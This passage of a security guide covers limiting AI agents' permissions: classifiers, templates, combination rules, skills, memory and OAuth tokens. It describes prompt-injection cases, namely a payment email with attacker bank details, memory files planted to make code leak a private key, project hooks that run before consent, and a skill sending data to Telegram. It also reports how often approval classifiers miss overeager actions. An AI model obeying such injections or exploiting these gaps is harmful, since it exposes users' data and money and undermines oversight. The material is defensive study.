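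The operating-system sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. The agent can mostly work without interruption inside the sandbox because the damage it can do there is limited. Anthropic has also built an automatic approver, a classifier that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. Tu and Tu point out that the 17% comes from a curated set of 52 actions. They cite an outside stress test in which the approver missed as many as 81%, and in which 36.8% of actions were of kinds it does not examine. The approver is also a model and has the same weakness as the one it supervises. Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

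If the reminder job sent nine emails a night and a person had to approve each one, the finance team would have to make 2,340 approvals a year, even though a program could check the recipients of nearly all those emails. Silverlock would reserve approvals for decisions that warrant them. In this job, credit notes warrant approval because no network rule or address list can determine whether a customer deserves $500 back.

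## Deciding how much access a job needs

A harness enforces whatever scope a company gives it, including a bad one. If the template for the reminder job allows payments to suppliers, the harness will carry them out. The extra access does no harm when the job runs normally, but an attacker could misuse it, or a model could use it by mistake. If a job has too little access, the work stops or goes back to a person.

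Companies notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one, which can go unnoticed for years, because someone complains about the missing one the next morning. Silverlock observes that policy owners may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a service for storing and managing code. In the paper's own example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

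### A person writes the template

A template written by hand is finished before any run reads text from outsiders, so that text cannot influence it. But its author has to foresee what the job will need, and the connected systems have to offer permissions that roughly match those needs.

Sometimes a job has no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorize each operation in their services. Xu counts one set as smaller than another only if the other allows everything it does and more. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's office services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had two or more sufficient sets, none of which contained a smaller sufficient set. For tasks built from Google's resources, the share was 3.2%. Xu generated the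 tasks from the tables, so these rates do not show how often a company would meet the problem.

Listing the accounts in Google Analytics takes one operation. A read-only permission that includes it covers 73 operations across three services, while an editing permission covers 148 across two. A company that mainly fears unwanted changes would choose the read-only permission, but one that wants to expose fewer services might choose the editing permission.

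Official risk ratings can hide such differences. Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4. For one administrative task, Xu found two sufficient permissions, both rated 4, but one reached 355 endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts requests) and the other reached 11. Models don't reliably make the best choice between grants either. When six frontier models chose from lists of grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% another option matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

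### A classifier reads the task

For one-off requests to a general office assistant, a classifier can predict the permissions needed from the wording of each request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how well this works. In the full design, an agent receives a permission only if its department is allowed to hold it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the agent's other permissions. The classifier is separate from the agent and runs before the agent starts, so the agent cannot influence the prediction to get more access.

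*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses an invented software company, TechCorp. A language model wrote 600 requests in the style of employees in six departments. A separate model call labeled each request with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading the database or sending external email. One reviewer independently labeled 60 requests and disagreed with the model on 20. After rechecking, the reviewer attributed 10 of these disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and left 2 undecided. Even with a written policy, a careful person can evidently misjudge what a task needs.

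Noyan gives four high-risk permissions a weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1. An agent with all 15 has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Each safeguard's score is the average weight it removes over 100 test requests. Role limits, which are the same for every request from a department, removed 8.65 of 31 points, or 27.9%. With the classifier added, the system removed 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

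| Safeguards | Average weight removed | Share of 31 | Requests missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus rules against combinations | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The comparison starts from an agent that holds every permission in the taxonomy. Many companies already have role limits, and for them the more relevant result is that the classifier still removed 17.5 of the 22.35 points those limits left, or 78.3%.

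The recommended classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained on the other 500 requests. It gives a confidence for each permission, and the system grants a high-risk permission only if that confidence is at least 0.8. The thresholds for the lower tiers are 0.6 and 0.4. With these settings, the classifier withheld at least one needed permission on 21 of the 100 requests. Adding role limits raised that number to 23.

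Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block actions in a real company: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged across the permission types. No configuration met both conditions. The recommended one had a precision of 0.915 but missed the 10% limit by a wide margin. A stricter setting reached 0.941 but withheld a needed permission on 27% of requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, reduced that rate to 10% at its most permissive setting, but with a precision of only 0.697.

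Model size may not be the main obstacle, although Noyan did not test a larger model, which might do better. A quarter of the recommended classifier's over-grants involved permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan proposes splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data. When a fixed list replaced the classifier for decisions on external email, precision rose to 0.940 and the share of requests missing a permission fell to 18%. Tu and Tu cite similar errors on the AuthBench benchmark, where frontier models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access.

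### What the exposure score leaves out

The exposure score rises with every permission a safeguard removes, even one the task needs. Suppose a request needs one permission of weight 2 and one of weight 1. A perfect classifier would remove the other 28 points and score 90.3%. A classifier that also removed the permission of weight 2 would score 96.8%, although the agent could no longer do the work. Removing everything would score 100%. When Noyan added role limits to the classifier in the study, the score rose from 84.2% to 84.4% only because the limits removed permissions that two requests needed.

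The published figures also imply that a classifier that makes no mistakes could achieve an exposure score of at most about 86%. The classifier alone left 4.89 points per request, of which 0.53 were over-grants. The requests therefore needed at least 4.36 points of permissions, and (31 − 4.36) / 31 = 85.9%. A higher score would require withholding needed permissions, so the exposure score is meaningful only alongside the share of requests that lack a permission they need.

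The test used only 100 requests, so a measured rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14% to 30%. The training and test requests come from the same six departments, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a new department. The company is also synthetic, and real employees often leave out context that a generated request includes. Noyan compared predictions with labels but did not run an agent. An agent might have found another way to finish a task or failed for unrelated reasons.

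All 600 requests are legitimate, so the study did not measure resistance to attack. Someone who can influence the wording of a task could make the classifier grant more access, up to the role limits. Another gap is that a task can grow after the classifier has set its permissions. An engineer's agent may start by reading an incident ticket, then find that it needs to inspect the code and run it. The classifier receives only the first request, so it must either withhold access to the code or grant it in case the agent needs it.

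For the reminder job, a classifier would be more useful for drafting the template than for setting permissions every night. The task description does not change, so a fixed classifier would make the same prediction on all 260 runs. A person can correct any errors in that prediction once and save the result as the template.

### A model chooses from approved templates

Some tasks depend on information the agent has not yet read. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a caterer's email and pay from the team's account. The payee and the amount are in the email, so nobody can write the exact permission in advance. If a model writes the permission after reading the email, the sender can influence what it allows.

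In *Trident*, an administrator writes the outer limits for all tasks and a library of templates with blanks. One template permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account that must come from a vendor record on file. Before the agent reads the email, a model chooses templates using only the request, the administrator's policy and the tool descriptions. The model can narrow a template, for example by lowering the cap to an amount the employee named, but it cannot widen one or write its own. An ordinary program checks the choice and later fills in the account from the vendor's record, so it will not use new bank details that an attacker adds to the email.

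This approach could also tighten the reminder job. A template could permit one reminder to each address that belongs to a customer with an overdue invoice that night, and nobody would have to edit the template each night.

*Trident* reports tests with four models on 45 tasks, in nearly all of which part of the plan depends on outside text. With its defense in place, agents under attack completed 54% to 74% of tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% to 68.1% of the time against undefended agents, and 3.4% to 4.8% of the time against defended agents when the testers granted every approval request. None would have succeeded against defended agents if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. In Progent, an earlier system, the model that updates the policy also reads tool results, and 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded when the testers approved all of its updates. The two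 systems differ in other ways, but the comparison supports keeping outside text away from whatever sets the scope.

The researchers chose not to test the latest frontier models, which resist these attacks better, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current agents. With the protection, each run cost $0.10 to $0.24 and led to about one approval request. Under attack, the agents completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks in which outside text determined which actions to take. A company also has to write the administrator's policy, although one trial with generic limits had similar results. The policy is mainly useful as a firm limit on what a user can approve.

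### Judging each action

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for every task. The model sees the user's request and other information that the developer trusts, such as a list of colleagues' addresses. In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy permits email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids deleting anything. An ordinary program then checks each action against the policy, so an injected instruction cannot change the rules during the task.

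In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks under Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The test also included a planted email with instructions to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The model that writes the policy can misinterpret what the user wants, and it cannot predict actions that depend on text it is not allowed to read.

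Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) leaves more of the decision until the agent acts. It combines fixed rules with an AI reasoning engine that can allow, deny or challenge each action. The engine's decision depends on who is asking, what that person is working on and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie is authorized to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. The employee who prompted it works on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use the document. The engine challenges the employee to confirm the action and get approval from the team that owns the document. If the employee fails these challenges, the system can cut off the employee's access.

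An engine that takes the job's purpose into account can catch misuse that a fixed scope permits. Suppose the reminder run emails the nine late customers and then starts on forty others who owe nothing. The template allows mail to any address on file, but the engine could stop these emails because they don't serve the job's purpose.

The engine can be wrong about any action. If it challenged 1% of harmless actions and a reminder run made 20, the chance of at least one needless interruption would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming independent errors. At night, there may be nobody to respond. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early internal deployments improved the detection of access abuse. InfoQ (2026) predicts that smaller security teams will have trouble with false positives, intent, auditing and cost, and notes that software vendors would have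 to let customers authorize individual actions. Neither publication gives error rates.

Silverlock prefers to reduce the agent's access so that fewer actions need judging, but considers limiting access and judging individual actions compatible. Google also keeps fixed rules beneath its reasoning engine, because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify. For a repeated job, a small fixed scope should come first, since it settles most questions with little effort and an auditor can read it. Judging individual actions is more valuable for a general assistant, whose fixed scope has to be broad because nobody can predict the next request.

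### Forbidden combinations

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private data, read text from outsiders and send information out has everything an attacker needs to steal the data through prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A combination rule removes one permission from any task that would otherwise have a dangerous set.

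Noyan tested three such rules. The first two remove web access and external email, respectively, from an agent that can read the database. The third removes web access from an agent that can read uploaded files. The first two exempt departments whose normal work needs both permissions. Finance, for example, may read the database and email outside auditors. When applied after the recommended classifier, the rules never removed anything, because the classifier had already left out the forbidden pairs. Without the exemptions, they would have made five more of the 100 test requests impossible.

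Noyan then tested the rules as a backstop by removing the classifier and applying them to each department's full role limits before the task started. The rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 9 of 150 legitimate tasks in Engineering (6%), 20 of 90 in Security (22%) and 28 of 90 in Data and Analytics (31%).

The rules blocked so many tasks because role limits include everything a department might need. Every department may read uploaded files, so the rule about uploads removed web access from every Data and Analytics task. The 28 tasks this blocked needed the web, but none involved an uploaded file. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both halves of the forbidden pair.

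A check during the run would refuse one permission of a pair only after the agent had used the other. An analyst's agent that never opened an uploaded file could use the web freely. This should avoid nearly all of the 57 refusals, but Noyan did not test it because the dataset does not include the order in which agents use their permissions. The agent would also hold both credentials until the refusal, so an attacker who got around the check could use them.

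A check of this kind has to remember what the run has read. If an agent reads a confidential file and then gives up its permission to read files, the contents are still in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep a record of three properties for the whole session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. A session may acquire any two of them but not the third, and sub-agents inherit the record. The agent would also see a price for each additional permission, which rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The multiplier is

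s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden set that the session would have. It is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The price is meant to steer the agent toward actions that need less access, while software outside the model enforces the limit. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

Taken literally, their rule would forbid the reminder job, which reads private invoices and customers' comments and sends external email. The finance team could exempt the job, as Noyan exempts Finance, but the danger would remain. It would be better for the accounting connector to leave out the comments and other free text. The agent would then read little text written by outsiders, and could still send reminders based on dates, amounts and addresses. If it needs the comments to propose credit notes, the team could move those proposals to a separate job that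 cannot send email.

### Revising a template from its logs

However a company sets the first scope, it will find mistakes once the agent runs. One way to collect evidence of them is the observe-only mode in Noyan's design, which gives the agent everything its role allows and logs each action that a narrower scope would have blocked. This mode avoids interrupting the work but provides no protection, so it makes most sense as a short trial.

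Silverlock describes a permission review that continues after enforcement begins. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If work fails because the harness keeps refusing the same action, the system may propose adding a permission, provided the task's definition and the owner of the resource support it. A policy owner decides in both cases. The evidence comes from the harness and the network rather than the model, because an attacker who can influence the model can also influence its account of what it needed.

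Repeated refusals alone do not justify wider access, since an attacker can make an agent attempt a forbidden action until it looks routine. A refusal may also mean that people are doing the work the wrong way. When Noyan first compared the generated requests with TechCorp's role limits, 46 needed a permission that the department lacked. Noyan widened some limits, for example by giving Finance access to the issue tracker. In other cases, the written policy changed. People's requests for their own personal data now go from Legal to Data and Analytics, and Legal still has no access to the database. After the revisions, 3 conflicts remained.

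Suppose the first draft of the finance team's template included one permission the job didn't need and lacked one it did, and the team reviews it after 65 runs (all the figures are invented). The draft let the agent read the team's mailbox as well as send mail, because the mail connector offered the two permissions together. According to the log, the agent sent 585 reminders and read no messages. It might still need to read mail in rare cases, such as when a reminder bounces, so the reviewer asks who handles those. A clerk does, and the team removes access to the mailbox, which prevents an injected comment from making the agent search years of correspondence.

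The draft also limited credit notes to $200. The harness refused 18 larger proposals, none above $500. In 11 cases, delivery records confirmed that the company had overcharged the customer, and a clerk later entered the credit by hand. The other seven followed comments from one customer who demanded money and had no records to support the claim. The 11 confirmed cases justify raising the limit to $500, with a person still approving each credit note. Unsupported claims don't justify raising it, regardless of how many there are.

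A change applies only to later runs, so if the team approves the new limit on Tuesday morning while Monday's run is paused, that run keeps its $200 limit. Otherwise, a customer's comment in Monday's run could help persuade a reviewer to widen the access of the agent that read it. The rule also simplifies audits, because each run has one template from start to finish.

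## What a playbook may and may not change

A scope limits what a run can do, while a playbook describes how the team wants the work done. Most agent products call a playbook a skill. It can contain instructions, code and a list of the access it needs. Only the template grants permissions, so editing any of these can change how a run uses its permissions, but not which ones it has.

### Instructions, code and requests

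Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out a common format in which a skill is a folder with one required file of instructions and optional folders for scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, the agent receives only each skill's name and description. It loads the instructions when a task matches the description, and the other files when it needs them. An experimental field lists tools that the skill may use.

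| Part | Reminder playbook (illustration) | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Send a polite reminder a week after the due date and a firmer one after a month | What the agent tries to do |
| Code | A script that adds up what each customer owes | Anything the job's scope already lets it change |
| Access list | Read invoices and addresses, send reminders, propose credit notes, read the team's mailbox | Nothing, unless a person adds the access to the template |

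A playbook's instructions, like the rest of the prompt, can't change what the agent is allowed to do, as Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Code. If someone edited the reminder playbook to allow credit notes of $900, the agent might propose one, but the harness would refuse it. However, the scope limits recipients and not tone, so an edit telling the agent to threaten court action after three days would work. Instructions therefore need review too.

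Code runs with whatever authority the job has. In the reminder job, the agent cannot write and run its own programs, but the harness can run this one reviewed script in a sandbox. Scripts in public skills often have much more freedom. They run inside the user's session, with the files, network access and credentials that the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. It used a model-based scanner to read each skill and found signs that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials. Only 5.4% looked malicious or suspicious. Some of the researchers work for the company that built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

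Pandey and colleagues note that in at least one major agent, putting a tool on the access list removes the confirmation prompts for it and leaves every other tool available. The list is easy to misread as a limit, but there it only reduces oversight of the tools it names. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any tools. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do and 39% included something it showed no sign of doing, with some lists doing both. The remaining 22% matched.

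Per-job scoping treats the list as a request. The reminder playbook still lists read access to the team's mailbox, but the finance team removed that permission from the template, so the run does not get it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for skills. Each skill declares its requested permissions, and software outside the model allows an action, refuses it or prompts the user. In tests with malicious instructions placed in skills, attack success fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the text, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions also need a list of allowed targets, which is how the reminder job limits its recipients.

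### Named versions

The template for the reminder job names one version of one playbook, and the harness loads only that version. The run also cannot read other jobs' playbooks or memory. For example, a fraud-checking playbook might list the amounts that trigger a check. If a reminder run could read it, an injected comment could make the run email that list to a customer. Naming the playbook also means the agent doesn't have to choose one. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* warns that a new skill with too broad a description can take over tasks meant for another.

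The run cannot edit its own playbook either. If it could, an attacker who manipulated the agent with a single comment could have it rewrite the instructions for every later run.

Fixing the version, known as pinning, also protects the job from colleagues' changes. In Anthropic's system, a request that doesn't specify a version gets the latest one, so an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what production agents run. Anthropic advises companies to have someone other than the author review every update as a new deployment, and to keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

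Cloudflare puts skills in a central library that keeps old versions, and agents can read the library but not change it. Its safety depends on how well the company controls who may publish to it. Teams can override the organization's skills with local ones. This helps a team with unusual needs, but a local file could replace the reviewed reminder playbook, so the template should specify the playbook's source as well as its version.

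NVIDIA uses signatures, which let software check a file regardless of where it was stored. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a single signature for a skill's whole folder, including its scripts and reference documents. Under strict checking, adding one file makes verification fail. NVIDIA signs permissions separately, in policy bundles. According to *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory*, a central system writes, signs and distributes these policies, and the workspace verifies them at startup and on every call. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* also describes a signed record for each piece of work that lists its task, resources, tools, duration and approval mode, much like a job's scope. If different people hold the signing keys for playbooks and policies, someone who can publish a playbook cannot give it permissions.

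Cloudflare's design is simpler for a company that runs all its agents on one platform. Signatures are more useful when playbooks pass between systems, because the check does not depend on trusting every store along the way. Pinning is still necessary with signatures, because a withdrawn version still has a valid signature, and an attacker who could choose the version could bring back a known flaw. The finance team would roll back a bad update by entering the earlier version in the template. Later runs would load that version, but a run already waiting would keep the one it started with unless someone canceled the run.

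Neither design shows that a playbook is safe. NVIDIA acknowledges that a signature proves only that the released skill is the one that someone signed. The signature also covers only the skill's folder. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 marketplace skills that declared outside dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. The code that such a skill downloads can change while its signature remains valid. Anthropic says that pinning, signatures and source review help against malicious code but miss prompt injection.

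### Actions that the task does not need

A reviewer also has to notice when a playbook includes actions unrelated to the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that records work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the skill also has the agent send the report, network settings and traces of the user's command history to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram. Sending the report would be acceptable if the user had asked for it, so nobody can judge the action without knowing the task.

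SkillScope, the system they built, combines a skill's instructions and scripts into one graph. Each action is a node, such as "send report", and the links show what leads to it and what data it uses. A language model compares every action with the skill's declared purpose and keeps the doubtful ones. The system then generates user requests that would lead to each doubtful action. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed. An action *a* is excessive for a request *p* if

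¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

In words, either the request does not authorize the action or the task still succeeds without it.

SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 of these upheld about 94%. Using a different scanner and a smaller sample, Pandey and colleagues flagged 12% of skills for authority beyond the task. In 84% of the skills SkillScope confirmed, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them.

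SkillScope restricts an action by removing it from the skill's normal sequence and making it conditional. For example, the agent may send the report only if the user asks. The system writes the condition into the instructions and, where necessary, moves the excessive part of a script into a separate program. In a test on 95 skills, the number of excessive actions, counted separately for each task, fell from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks still succeeded, compared with only 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead.

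Much of this depends on models. They decide whether an action fits the skill's purpose, whether a request authorizes it and whether the task succeeds without it, and they help rewrite the scripts. In human-labeled cases, GPT-5.1 found 93.1% of the excessive actions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 84.4%. The restriction also relies on a model, because the agent has to read the condition and follow it. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the 54 remaining cases to agents that missed the condition among the surrounding text.

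SkillScope is therefore a good way to improve a playbook before release, but a limit that must always hold belongs in the scope. Deleting steps should also work better for a playbook that serves only one job. A general skill has to keep the Telegram step for users who want it, but a reviewer can delete that step from the reminder job's playbook because the job never needs it.

### Settings that take effect too early

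Review doesn't protect the user if something in the folder takes effect before anyone has approved it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code. In the most direct case, a developer copies a project to review a proposed change, and an attacker has put a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point, in the project's settings file. Claude Code read the settings during startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran without consent.

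Anthropic fixed all three flaws by processing a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet. The fix lets users refuse, but it does not help someone who trusts every folder without looking.

Nobody is there to answer a prompt when the reminder job starts at night, so consent has to come from the earlier review of the template. The harness should check the playbook's version and signature before parsing any of the files. It should never treat a file from elsewhere, such as a customer's attachment, as settings.

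### Memory between runs

Memory means a team doesn't have to explain the same things to the agent every night, but a prompt injection saved in memory loads whenever the memory does, even after the original comment or web page is gone.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using four models and the files of a fictional software engineer. They found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files through outside content. They then planted instructions directly in the files, including one that told the agent to make every new Python file print the user's private key, supposedly to help with license audits. Planted instructions could influence both the current session and later ones, though success varied widely by model and by the attacker's goal. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the agents treat memory files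 as more privileged than other text, which would make the files harder to change but anything planted in them more persuasive.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes an attack that began when a developer copied a project, let the agent help and approved the installation of a dependency. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and global hooks, where it could affect other projects even after a restart. Gadgil and colleagues describe a similar demonstration by Cisco against Claude Code and report that Anthropic has closed the route it used.

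In the reminder job, a customer might write that its account is in dispute and ask not to be contacted until further notice. If the agent saves this as a note, every later run may skip that customer. The scope cannot prevent this, because skipping a customer doesn't break any limit. The finance team could avoid the problem by having the harness write the memory and record only invoice numbers and reminder dates. Any other notes would go to a clerk.

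Where a job needs freer notes, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes controls that can help. A company can make a shared store read-only and let agents write to separate ones. The system logs which session wrote each memory and can restore an earlier version. These records help a company clean up after a planted note, but only once someone has noticed it.

### Sharing lessons between jobs

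Isolation also keeps jobs from learning from one another. Suppose the reminder runs show that customers pay sooner when an email quotes their purchase-order number. The job that prepares claims for the company's lawyers could benefit from this, but it cannot read the reminder job's memory. With dozens of jobs, the company would pay for agents to rediscover the same things.

A person can still pass the lesson on. The run would save its proposal where no other run loads it. The playbook's owner would then check the proposal against payment records and publish new versions for the jobs that need the change. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* shows what such a review could include. Software scans the skill for risky behavior and looks for duplicates in the catalog. Agents then attempt tasks with and without the skill, because a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent's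 work worse. The owner documents the skill's purpose and risks before signing it. Anthropic asks skill authors for three to five test queries, including some for which the agent should not use the skill.

Review delays useful lessons, and small ones may never seem worth reviewing. A reviewer may also approve a planted lesson if the only evidence for it is the agent's own account. The delay is still worth accepting for the reminder job, where a bad lesson would affect customers every night. A freely editable memory could do less damage in a research assistant that reads public documents and reports to one person.

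### The customer's lawyer

Suppose the approved playbook instructs the agent to email a customer's lawyer if the customer has one, but the scope allows email only to addresses on file. An invoice comment gives a lawyer's address, so the agent tries to send the email, and the harness blocks it. The playbook's signature shows who approved the instructions but grants no access. Blocking the email is correct even if the lawyer is genuine, because the run can't reliably distinguish that address from an attacker's.

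The agent might then send the reminder to the customer instead. The scope allows this, but the customer may have asked the company to deal only with the lawyer. The playbook should therefore tell the agent to send nothing and leave such cases to a clerk. The agent could still fail to follow this instruction. A team that considers the mistake serious should have a clerk mark these customers in the accounting ledger, so that the connector can withhold their invoices from the run.

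The clerk can then call the customer on a known number, confirm the lawyer's address and replace the customer's address on file with it. From the next night, the run can write to the lawyer using the existing template.

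## Connectors and credentials issued for one job

The mail provider would have accepted the agent's email to the lawyer. A connector gets access to a system with a token, a string of characters that the system accepts in place of a password. A token for sending mail rarely limits who may receive it. Only the harness checked the lawyer's address against the job's scope. The token's own limits would have mattered much more if a bug in the harness had let the email through or a thief had copied the token. A company can reduce the possible damage by giving each run tokens that cover only that run's work.

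### What a connector allows once it is on

An administrator who connects a mailbox may see a single switch, but the token behind it can let an agent search, send, forward and delete mail. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for linking agents to tools, and its *Security Best Practices* describes how such a broad token can cause harm. A server lists every permission it offers, the agent's software requests them all, and an attacker later finds the token in a log. The attacker can then use files, databases and administrative functions without triggering another consent prompt. Revoking the token disrupts every workflow that depends on it. The logs are also less informative because every action is recorded under the same broad permission.

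The finance team can set limits for the reminder job at five levels.

| Level | Accounting connector (illustration) | Mail connector (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| System | The accounting ledger, but not payroll | The company's mail service |
| Operation | Read invoices and addresses; propose credit notes | Send, but not search, forward or delete |
| Record | The team's overdue invoices and those customers' addresses | The team's own sending account |
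| Argument | Credit notes of up to $500 | Replies go to the finance team |
| Recipient | Proposals go to the team's approver | The customer's address on file |

The limit on replies shows why the team needs the finer levels. If the agent could choose the reply address, an injected comment could make it use an attacker's address. Every reminder would still go to the right customer, but their replies, perhaps with bank details, would go to the attacker.

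A token usually can't carry all five limits, because each provider decides which limits its tokens support. Most tokens can limit access to a system and a group of operations, and some can limit it to particular records. The harness or connector generally has to check amounts and recipients.

### Making a token for one run

The agent service has a lasting identity with broad access because it runs many jobs. When the reminder run starts, a broker outside the model uses this identity to get tokens with narrower access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a procedure the broker can use. OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password.

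The broker sends a request to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The request includes a token for the person the run acts for, here the finance manager, and may include another for the agent service. It also lists the target system and the permissions the run needs. The server checks the tokens, applies its policy and either rejects the request or returns a new token. In one of the standard's examples, the new token works at a single backend service for 60 seconds.

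The broker should request a separate token for each connector. If a request names several permissions and several systems, it asks for every permission at every system. Suppose the broker requested "read" and "send" for both accounting and mail:

{read, send} × {accounting, mail} = {(read, accounting), (read, mail), (send, accounting), (send, mail)}

The run needs to read accounting records and send mail. But the token would also let it read mail, access that the finance team removed from the template after 65 runs. Making a separate request for each system avoids this.

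Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. To prevent this, the harness can create a pair of cryptographic keys and keep the private one. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies how the authorization server ties a token to the public key. The harness then signs a new proof for every request. The proof contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving system checks all of these, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

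Silverlock would have the credential expire no later than the end of the task. The harness can renew it during the run, but a renewal cannot exceed the original ceiling or restore access the run has since lost. A run that pauses for two days needs new tokens when it resumes.

The company may also need to stop a run before its tokens expire. Anthropic gives each Cowork session a reduced token that can be revoked without revoking the user's. With a similar arrangement, an administrator could stop Tuesday's reminder run without signing out the finance manager or interrupting Monday's run, which might still be waiting for approval.

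### What the token standards leave unsolved

Token exchange does not guarantee a narrow token because, as Silverlock notes, the authorization server's policy determines what the server issues. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each permission to the service that uses it. "Read invoices" might include customers' comments in one accounting product and exclude them in another, so the finance team has to check what the permission covers.

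The original token normally remains valid after the exchange, so the narrow token offers little protection if the agent can read a file containing the broker's broad one. Revoking the original token also doesn't automatically revoke the one issued from it. If an administrator revokes the finance manager's token at 9:00 and the run's token expires at 9:10, the run can continue for ten minutes unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. Short lifetimes limit this delay but require more frequent renewals.

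A token can list every party that passed authority along, such as an agent that delegated work to a sub-agent. The list helps investigators, but the standard forbids the receiving system from using earlier parties in the list to decide on access. The broker must therefore include any limit from an earlier step in the new token's own permissions, or the limit is lost.

The proof used in key binding leaves out the body of the request, which matters especially for agents. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a connector receives every request at one web address and by one method, POST, with the tool and its arguments in the body. A proof for reading an invoice therefore differs from one for proposing a credit note only in its time and identifier. Fett and colleagues allow developers to add more information to a proof but do not standardize it, so the harness still needs to check the full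 request itself.

The private key must also be out of reach of code that the agent runs. An attacker who controls the program that signs requests can produce valid proofs while that program is online, even if the key can't leave its secure storage. The attacker could also sign proofs with future dates and copy them for later use. A system can block proofs signed in advance by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value.

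Neither standard includes the job itself. Silverlock points out that they define no task template and no way to reduce access during a run. A newer proposal, AAuth, covers individual agent instances, missions and tool permissions, but its July 2026 version was still a draft. For now, a company needs its own software to connect its templates to its tokens.

### What the Model Context Protocol covers

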